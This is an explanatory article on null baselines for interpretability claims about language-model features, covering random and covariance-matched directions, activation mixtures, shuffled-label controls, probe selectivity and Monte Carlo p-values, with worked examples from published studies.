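# Null baselines for claims about features learned by neural networks

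## What a null baseline tests in interpretability

A null baseline is a comparison case that lacks the property a researcher claims to have found but shares other properties that might have produced the same result. In a drug trial, a placebo is the null baseline because it matches the drug in look, taste and schedule but lacks the active ingredient. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, researchers typically claim that a part of the network represents a certain concept. They need null baselines because many things besides a representation of the concept can make that claim look true.

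Such claims have started to matter outside research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of a team at the AI company Anthropic that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor them by reading their internal activations. People who use such monitors depend on claims about what those activations mean.

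### Activations, directions and a sentiment example

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe raw activations as "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents. A common working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. Their dot product, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the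 activation extends along the direction.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment. They filled a film-review template with positive or negative words, recorded the activations at the adjective, and took the difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews. Four other methods gave similar directions in the first layer of the small model GPT-2. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction's similarity to any of them was at most 0.024.

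One of those methods used a probe, which is a classifier trained on activations, in this case from sentences labeled positive or negative. The probe learns weights that separate the two classes, and its accuracy on new sentences measures how easily one can predict sentiment from the activations. The weights of a linear probe form a direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of many. Each unit, or latent, has an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A researcher might find a latent that fires on praise and call it the sentiment latent. Some researchers question whether an SAE is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most of a network's own neurons are understandable without a second model, and Shone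 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. But the claim that a neuron is about sentiment needs a baseline as much as the same claim about a latent.

Reading a direction changes nothing in the network. Three other tools do change it:

- Ablation removes a feature's contribution. For a direction v, the activation h becomes h − (h·v)v, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that the model Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, ablated a sentiment direction at every token and layer, and saw accuracy fall from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%.
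- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so h becomes h + αv. With increasingly negative multiples, the model continued a glowing review in an increasingly hostile tone.
- Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, say from "This movie was great" into "This movie was terrible". Directional patching copies only the component along v. In Pythia-1.4B this flipped the model's verdict on 53.5% of real review phrases with the best sentiment direction, and on 0.6% with a random one.

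Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about each emotion, averaged the activations, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

53.5% against 0.6% looks decisive, and for some claims it is. To say which ones takes a little statistics.

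A null hypothesis is a precise statement that the effect of interest is absent. A test statistic is a number, computed from the data, that grows as the data depart further from what the null hypothesis predicts. For ablation, the statistic could be the drop in accuracy, and the null hypothesis could be that the sentiment direction behaves like a random direction. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

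Nobody has a formula for how much accuracy a random direction costs a particular network, so researchers simulate. They draw B random directions, ablate each one in turn and record the drops. If b of the drops are at least as large as the one for the sentiment direction, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the sentiment direction. Under the null hypothesis, this direction is drawn from the same distribution as the random ones, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance that it ranks k-th or higher is k/(B + 1). When b random draws match or beat it, its rank is b + 1, so the chance of ranking at least that high is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

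*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives the same formula another way. Under the null hypothesis, the true tail probability q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given q, the count b follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over q gives every count from 0 to B the same probability, 1/(B + 1), so the chance of a count of b or fewer is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

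Reporting the plain fraction b/B instead produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, b/B passes whenever b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, that happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. Worse, b/B can equal zero. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 random permutations. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and correcting for the number of tests can't remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Testing every latent of a large SAE this way creates the same problem.

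According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact for shuffled labels when the shuffles are effectively distinct from one another and from the original labeling. Phipson and Smyth show that if repeats can occur, as in most software, the formula slightly overstates p, which makes the test conservative.

With B null draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when no draw matches the target. However large the real effect, p cannot fall below 0.25 with 3 draws, about 0.048 with 20, or about 0.0099 with 100.

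In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) compared ablating a valence direction (pleasant versus unpleasant) in the model Qwen3-8B with ablating each of three random directions. Ablating the valence direction cut sentiment accuracy from 87.6% to 50.5%, while ablating a random direction lowered it by 0.08 points on average, a gap that Radwan reports as 196 standard deviations. The drop itself is hard to doubt, since it amounts to 324 of the 872 test sentences. The figure of 196 is less trustworthy because its denominator, 0.19 points, is estimated from three numbers and corresponds to fewer than two sentences. Three draws also give very little information about how often a random direction does serious damage, and a hundred would have given much more.

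### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports a standard analysis that divides the image into small cubes called voxels and tests each voxel for a change in signal between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

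Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels (8,064 × 0.001). Noise in neighboring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to cluster. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. The mistake was common at the time. In the journal version of the study, the same group found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no correction.

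The dead salmon was a null baseline because the scanner, photographs and software were the same as in a real study, but the subject could not think. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks. They use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation produced by running a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They collect cases from probing, SAEs and several other methods, and add their own example of a probe that finds some sentiment in a language model with random weights.

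They also point out that the analogy is limited, because a correction for multiple tests eliminates the salmon result but not the harder cases in networks, where an effect is far above chance yet no larger than the same analysis finds in a randomized network. They propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of where the result came from.

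Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail. A familiar one is estimation error, where the result changes with the random seed, dataset or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them. For example, a sentiment direction fitted to sixty adjectives might look rather different if fitted to another sixty. Another is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a network stored sentiment along a curve, the best straight direction would still describe it poorly.

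Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. In a small example from the paper, an input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two internal units A and B, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output still equals X when B is deleted, which fits the explanation that only A carries X to the output, but deleting A gives the same result and supports B equally well. Ruling out both explanations requires a different experiment. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, whereas the B-only explanation predicts 0. Doing the same to B refutes the A-only explanation.

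The fourth failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can read sentiment from the activations, but people often report it as evidence that the network computes or uses sentiment.

Null baselines do not help equally with all four problems. Méloux and colleagues say that standard statistical practice can address estimation error and that explicit nulls deal with much of the mismatch problem. They consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, and redundant pathways like A and B require a richer set of interventions. A sentiment direction could outperform every null in this section and still be only one of several routes by which the network produces its output.

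### From present to causally used

The mismatch problem is easier to spot if we list the possible claims in order. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. It lists four claims, none of which implies the next: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used."

Sentiment is present if someone can recover it from the activations. This criterion is easy to meet. When the input contains the word "terrible", a probe can recover sentiment from an early layer that only passes on the word's identity.

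Researchers attribute an effect to a small set of components if those components account for most of it. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, traced GPT-2's performance on a film-review task to nine attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between token positions. A head can matter for this task because it matters for producing any fluent sentence. The suitable control is a set of components of the same kind, in the same layers, that matter as much to the model's output in general.

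A feature is perturbable if changing it changes the output. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, and so may an activation patched in from any other prompt, regardless of its topic.

The strongest of the four claims is causal use, which means that when the network runs normally, the sentiment of the text affects its output through this direction. A successful ablation comes closer to showing this than a probe does, but only if ablating a comparable direction unrelated to sentiment does less damage.

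Eftekharizadeh adds two qualifications. The last property does not strictly require the weaker ones, since a network could use a variable along a route that the usual measurements all miss. And a failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because it shows that one intervention at one place produced no good evidence of use, not that the network does not use the variable.

### What a baseline keeps and what it removes

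A null baseline keeps some properties of the target and removes others, so comparing the two tests only the effect of the removed properties. A gap between their results must come from those properties, and it can be attributed to a particular one only if the target and the baseline differ in nothing else.

Eftekharizadeh turns this into a procedure. The researcher matches the nuisance properties (the ones that could produce the result without the variable) as closely as the construction allows, removes the identity of the variable, and then measures whatever remains unmatched. The evidence is the amount by which the target's effect exceeds the control's. The last step is needed because controls that look matched often differ from the target. For example, suppose activations extend 10 units along the sentiment direction and half a unit along a random one. Both directions have length 1, but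 ablating the first changes the activation twenty times as much.

Here are three nulls for the same sentiment direction.

| Null | Keeps | Removes | What an excess over it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Network, texts, layer, length of the vector | The link to sentiment, and every effect of fitting a direction to data | This direction does more than an arbitrary one |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | Activations, number of examples, fitting procedure | The pairing of each text with its label | The result depends on the labels and not on the fitting alone |
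| Direction fitted in an untrained network | Architecture, texts, true labels, fitting procedure | Everything that training put into the weights | Training made sentiment easier to read |

Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 88% of new reviews correctly, compared with 54% for a cutoff along a random direction, 50% for a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and 70% for a probe on an untrained network. The 38-point gap between the trained network and the shuffled labels is good evidence that sentiment is present. But the probe on the untrained network also beats the shuffled labels by 20 points, because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random. Only the remaining 18 points are evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment. The Monte Carlo formula works with any of the three nulls, as long as each draw uses a new direction, a new shuffle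 or a new set of random weights. If probes on twenty untrained networks all score below 88%, p = 0.048, and this p-value applies only to the 18-point gap between the trained and untrained networks.

Probe accuracy cannot show that a network uses a feature, because measuring it involves no change to the network's output. A causal claim needs a statistic that measures an effect on the output, and this changes which nulls are suitable. Random and shuffled-label directions still work, since researchers can ablate them and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating the claimed feature. An untrained network does not work as a null here because it cannot classify reviews even before ablation.

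In the Pythia-2.8B ablation, removing the sentiment direction reduced accuracy by 38 points, while removing a small set of random directions changed the result by less than 1%. This rules out the idea that removing any single dimension severely impairs the model. But it shows less than the size of the gap suggests, because Tigges and colleagues used a direction that an optimizer had selected for its power to change the model's output, and the random directions were not optimized. A direction optimized in the same way for some unrelated contrast would have been a stricter control.

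A random direction is sometimes close to the baseline a claim needs. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered a model with a vector for negative states and gave it a tool for switching the steering off. Random directions of equal size test whether the model would switch off any disturbance, because they keep the disturbance and remove the negative content. The model switched them off significantly less often. This comparison does not rule out that the model would reject any learned direction with an equally noticeable effect on its writing.

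Sofroniew and colleagues used a different kind of control, comparing the effects of many emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the preference rating of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Comparing steered with unsteered activities shows only that steering has some effect. Comparing the vectors with each other gives stronger evidence that the effect depends on the emotion. Across 35 emotions, the size and sign of the shift followed each vector's correlation with the model's preferences before any steering (r = 0.85), a pattern that a general disturbance from steering would not be expected to produce.

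## Random directions as controls

A researcher who claims that a learned direction does more than a random one has to choose how to draw the random one. The simplest method produces directions along which real activations hardly vary, so almost any learned direction will beat them. Stricter methods preserve more of the statistics of real activations, and some published results that beat the simplest baseline fail against a stricter one.

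### Isotropic and norm-matched directions

An isotropic direction is equally likely to point anywhere. To draw one in d dimensions, a researcher takes d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length. This works because the joint density of these numbers depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any other direction chosen in advance. Its squared cosine similarities with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and each has the same expected value, 1/d. With 768 dimensions, the typical similarity is 1/√768, or about 0.036. The random direction in the GPT-2 sentiment study had a similarity of at most 0.024 to any of the five sentiment directions, which is not unusual for a random direction.

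An isotropic random unit vector is enough as a control for ablation, which depends only on the vector's direction. Steering also depends on the vector's length, and vectors built by averaging activations can have any length. A norm-matched control therefore gives the random vector the same length as the target: if g is an isotropic unit vector and v is the steering vector, the control is ‖v‖g. Some researchers first subtract g's component along v to make the control orthogonal to v. Matching the lengths makes the nominal strengths equal, but the realized edits may still differ.

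### Matching the covariance

Real activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. Their covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any unit direction u as uᵀΣu. To draw a covariance-matched direction, a researcher estimates Σ from the activations at many tokens, factors it as Σ = LLᵀ, draws a vector z of independent standard normals, and computes Lz, which has covariance Σ. Dividing Lz by its length gives the direction. Adding the mean activation μ to Lz instead gives a synthetic activation.

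Suppose activations in a 100-dimensional space have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 99. An isotropic draw has the same expected squared length on every axis, so the high-variance axis accounts for 1/100 of the expected total. For a covariance-matched draw, the expected squared length on each axis equals the variance there, so the high-variance axis accounts for 100/199 of the expected total, or just over half.

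This matters a great deal for ablation. If a unit direction has a share s of its squared length on the top axis, the variance of the activations along it is 100s + (1 − s). This variance averages 1.99 for isotropic directions. Covariance-matched directions have an average share of about 35% once each draw is rescaled to length 1, because the draws that lie mostly on the top axis are the longest and rescaling shrinks them most. The variance along these directions averages about 35, so ablating one removes roughly 18 times as much variance as ablating an isotropic direction. A learned direction that easily beats isotropic controls may do so just because it lies where activations vary most, and a covariance-matched control tests for that.

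The stricter control, a covariance-matched random direction, can overlap with the target. If the target is the top axis, the control contains much of it, so ablating the control also removes part of the target and the comparison understates the target's effect. Subtracting the overlap avoids this but removes the variance that the matching was meant to keep. In this example, it leaves an isotropic direction over the other 99 axes. Matching the covariance also does not reproduce artifacts from fitting a direction to labels, which require a shuffled-label control.

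### Mixtures of two activations

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, proposed a control that they call a mixture, which is the rescaled difference between two activations. A real mixture uses two activations picked at random from a large sample of text, while a synthetic mixture uses two synthetic activations. Subtracting two synthetic activations cancels their means and leaves L(z₁ − z₂), which has covariance 2Σ. After rescaling, this has exactly the same distribution as a covariance-matched direction. A real mixture has the same covariance, but it also keeps properties that a normal distribution lacks, such as the tendency of real activations to form clusters.

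The argument for mixtures rests on the assumption that features are linear. On that assumption, an activation x is roughly a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, where the weight fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

If we subtract one activation from another, b cancels:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ.

The difference between two real activations is a combination of the network's true features, even if nobody knows what those features are. This alone is a weak property, because when a layer has more features than dimensions, any vector can usually be written as a combination of feature directions. But the difference between two real activations contains only features that were active in at least one of the two inputs, which isn't guaranteed for a synthetic mixture.

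Suppose two tokens each activate 20 features at strength 1, with no feature in common and all 40 directions perpendicular. The difference between their activations has length √40, so after rescaling to length 1 each feature has a weight of about 0.16, positive for one token's features and negative for the other's. A single-feature direction of the same length has a weight of 1 on that feature. The comparison therefore tests whether a push along one feature has more effect than an equally long push spread over forty. A tie would not rule out that the target is a feature. Lee and Heimersheim add that the negative weights are probably less meaningful to the model, since they push inactive features below zero.

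### How a better baseline changed a result about SAEs

Lee and Heimersheim designed these controls to recheck a puzzling result from March 2024. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing activations in GPT-2 with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological because they seemed far too damaging for their size.

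Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tried to improve on isotropic random directions. They moved a real activation toward either another real activation or a synthetic one with the same mean and covariance as real data. Moving toward the real activation changed the output sooner, which supported the idea that networks are especially sensitive to their own features.

That design had a flaw, because moving an activation toward a target also removes part of the original. Moving a fraction t of the way gives (1 − t) times the original plus t times the target, so at the halfway point half of the original is gone. Adding an SAE latent's direction leaves the original in place. Lee and Heimersheim connect this difference to Lindsey's earlier finding that ablating a latent changes the output much more than doubling it, even though both edits move the activation equally far.

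Lee and Heimersheim compared the controls at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on about 2 million tokens of web text. At every token, they added a direction to the activation, scaled to lengths from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. They measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities P and the new ones Q. This is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero if the predictions do not change.

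Directions that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than mixtures, whether the targets were real or synthetic. Synthetic mixtures had larger effects than isotropic directions. Real and synthetic mixtures barely differed, so removing the subtraction also removed most of the gap that Heimersheim and Mendel had found between real and synthetic targets. Because they had subtracted the original activation for both kinds of target, the effect of the subtraction must have depended on the kind of target.

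The pathological errors mostly disappeared too. SAE reconstructions still did much more damage than isotropic changes of the same size, as Gurnee had found, but about as much as mixtures did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably at other layers.

The same change of baseline weakened a result in favor of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the given text. For every SAE they tried, these pushes changed the output more than isotropic ones, but some had less effect than a synthetic mixture. The pushes had more effect for SAEs with fewer active latents per token. They had no more effect for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output and not just its activations, than for ordinary ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that some end-to-end SAEs have latents that point in more isotropic directions.

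These comparisons come from one small model and use averages over tokens. The pattern was less clear for individual tokens. Still, the comparisons show that beating isotropic directions is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

One could build a mixture from SAE latents instead of real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested how well such mixtures imitate real activations. They moved activations at layer 1 toward various targets in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets and step 52 for covariance-matched ones.

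When they replaced each active latent with another of similar firing frequency, the average was step 50, not much better than the covariance-matched targets. When they also reproduced the cosine similarities between latents, the average was step 43. Their directions also subtract the original activation, and the advantage of matching the similarities shrank when they scaled the steps to each target's distance. Still, the result suggests that a random handful of latents is a weaker control than a real mixture, because features that occur together in real activations are related.

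### Random directions change behavior

Researchers often assume that a random direction should have no effect, so they count any effect of the target direction in full. Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of random directions.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship between characters. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction, the opposite direction, and one random perpendicular direction of equal length, with 100 stories per condition. The table gives the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths.

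| Steering vector | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Opposite of the probe direction | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random direction | −6.58 | −7.81 |

The 95% intervals for the random direction exclude zero at both strengths. About a quarter of the apparent effect of negative steering also occurs with a direction unrelated to the probe. Measured against the random direction instead of the unsteered model, the effect of negative steering at strength 16 shrinks to −17.78 points, and the effect of positive steering grows to +23.70.

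Jung and colleagues added the random direction but did not subtract it. Testing both would have helped distinguish two explanations. If adding and subtracting it both reduce social events, strong steering in general probably makes them rarer. If subtracting it increases them, this random direction happens to affect social content.

Their pilot experiment with Gemma-4-31B shows how useful the reversed sign can be. At strength 8, steering against the probe direction reduced the share of social events by 13.88 points, but steering along it also reduced the share, by 11.68 points, and most of the stories in both conditions had degenerated. Someone who had tried only the negative direction could easily have reported that it controlled the plot.

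In the other study, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English followed by a math problem in one of 12 languages. They built a vector for each language from the average difference between activations on English texts and on the same texts in that language, and added it during the forward pass to steer the model toward that language. They compared it with vectors for other languages and with random Gaussian vectors, all rescaled to the same length. They searched for the best layer, strength and position in the same way for every vector.

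| Vector added | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01 |
| Most distant language | 62.10 |
| Random, average of 3 draws | 62.43 |
| Nearest other language | 63.59 |
| The problem's own language | 65.87 |

The language's own vector improved accuracy by 4.86 points, but random vectors improved it by 1.42. The 3.44-point difference is the evidence that the vector's direction matters. Judging by the percentages, each language appears to have had 84 test problems, so the difference is about 35 problems out of 1,008. In Japanese, random vectors did better than the language's own vector, 60.32% against 55.95%. The vector for the most distant language did slightly worse on average than random ones, which suggests that a real language vector helps only if the language is related.

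### Why one random draw is not enough

The claim that a target beats random directions is about the whole distribution of random directions. With only one random draw, the Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 1/2, however many stories or test questions the researcher uses. Jung and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the probe direction against a single random direction at strength 16, but these reflect variation between stories, so they show only that the probe direction differs from that particular random direction. Jung and colleagues call a single random direction a limited control.

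How much random directions differ from one another depends on how they are sampled. In the 100-dimensional example, isotropic directions are all much alike, with very little of their length on the top axis. Covariance-matched directions vary far more. About a third have more than half of their squared length on that axis, and about a quarter have less than a tenth, so a single draw could give a very harsh control or a very mild one. With the compute needed to generate 100 stories using one random direction, a researcher could instead generate five stories with each of twenty directions. Each direction's effect would be estimated less precisely, but the experiment would give some idea of how much the effects vary between directions.

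### Are single neurons special?

Researchers also use random directions to test claims about neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the activation space. If a neuron's meaning depends on its alignment with that axis, a random direction in the same space should look less meaningful.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They collected activations for 624,712 sentences from four sources, then chose random coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons, and random directions. For each neuron and direction, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each list without knowing whether it held the highest-value sentences or ten random ones.

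| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 18% |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 38% |

The random directions did just as well as the neurons. A researcher who had compared neurons only with random sentences would have seen 80% against 14% and concluded that BERT's neurons represent concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to have something in common. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. On questions from Quora, the top sentences for one neuron were about the meanings of songs, while on Wikipedia they were about historical events with dates.

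The samples are small, so the difference between neurons and random directions has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way, and neurons could still have a moderate advantage. BERT's output coordinates also differ from the neurons studied in more recent work, which are hidden units inside MLP blocks. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of those hidden units separately, which gives their axes a special role in the computation.

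For claims about a whole set of d neurons, the natural null is a random rotation. The researcher fills a d × d matrix with independent standard normal values, uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make its columns perpendicular and of length 1, and takes them as new axes. Rotation preserves lengths, distances and linearly decodable information, and removes only the alignment with the neurons. Each new axis is a uniformly random direction, but the axes are all perpendicular to one another, as the neurons' axes are, whereas independently drawn directions generally would not be.

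Suppose one neuron responds only to dates and another only to music. After a 45-degree rotation, each new axis responds to both. For the same reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons with several meanings do not prove that features overlap, since a rotation can mix the neurons while the feature directions stay perpendicular. If neurons are special, an analysis that finds that each neuron responds to one feature should also find that rotated axes respond to several.

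To support the case for neurons, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the models and tools have changed since then. Cammarata notes that the result also depends on how weak an activation one counts. Running rotated axes through the same tools with the same thresholds would show how much of the 90% is specific to neurons.

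The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes a set of random-direction baselines in its study of what neurons compute. It also reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. This kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in each layer.

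Part of the rotation null for this result can be calculated without an experiment. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any activation look like draws from a normal distribution, and the largest 7.8% of such draws by magnitude hold about 38% of the total squared length. Keeping only the largest 320 rotated coordinates would therefore discard about 62% of the squared length. Comparing the resulting increase in loss with 2.9% would measure how much the neuron axes matter.

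Weaker sparsity is less impressive by this standard. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models and measured the share of neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The same shares of randomly rotated coordinates would hold about 86% and 67% of the squared length, so a random basis would account for much of the result in the smallest model.

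Other work compares neurons with rival methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with keyword search and trained classifiers. These comparisons help a user choose a tool, but they do not test whether the neuron axes are special, since a rotated set of axes might do equally well against the same methods.

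In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This would be strong evidence for the neuron basis if the same test often found such mixtures in rotated axes. If it found them in only 2% of rotated axes, the low rate would mostly reflect how the test decides that two concepts are unrelated.

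## Shuffled labels and permuted pairings

A method that fits a direction to labeled data always returns a direction, even when the labels are meaningless, and ablating that direction may still change a model's output. To find out how much of an effect arises this way, a researcher breaks the link between activations and labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure. For a sentiment direction, the researcher keeps the reviews and their activations, randomly shuffles the positive and negative labels among them, fits a new direction, and ablates it exactly as before.

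The researcher has to repeat the fit because different methods turn meaningless labels into very different directions. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the others. Subtracting the average activations of two randomly labeled groups gives a vector whose covariance is proportional to Σ, so it is in effect a covariance-matched direction, with about half its expected squared length on the top axis. A linear probe fitted by least squares to the same random labels, with many more examples than dimensions, has a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, which puts about one ten-thousandth of its expected squared length on that axis. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, ablating the difference of averages removes about 35 times as much variance as ablating the probe's direction, so neither would be a fair null for the other.

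### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe reads a property from the activations or just learns the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only if it recognizes each word and has memorized its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

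| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have reached much of it by looking words up. Shrinking the hidden layer helped prevent this, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not.

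Hewitt and Liang randomized the tags by word rather than by occurrence because if every occurrence of "dog" had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences. All probes would score near chance, and the comparison would not detect memorization. A shuffle by occurrence is still the right null for the claim that the activations carry any information about the tags, while the control task is a null for the stronger claim that the probe uses more than word identity.

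Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe on that layer. The gap in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, so it doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

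Other researchers have objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memorizer, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Because of this conflict, the paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags. They do contain some, because they encode word identity and the tags depend on it.

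*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations. A probe that memorizes thousands of arbitrary tags needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high. According to the paper, this measure does not require the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

### Random concepts

Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem with directions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a method called TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To get a vector for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and took the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary. The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly along this vector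 raises the network's zebra output.

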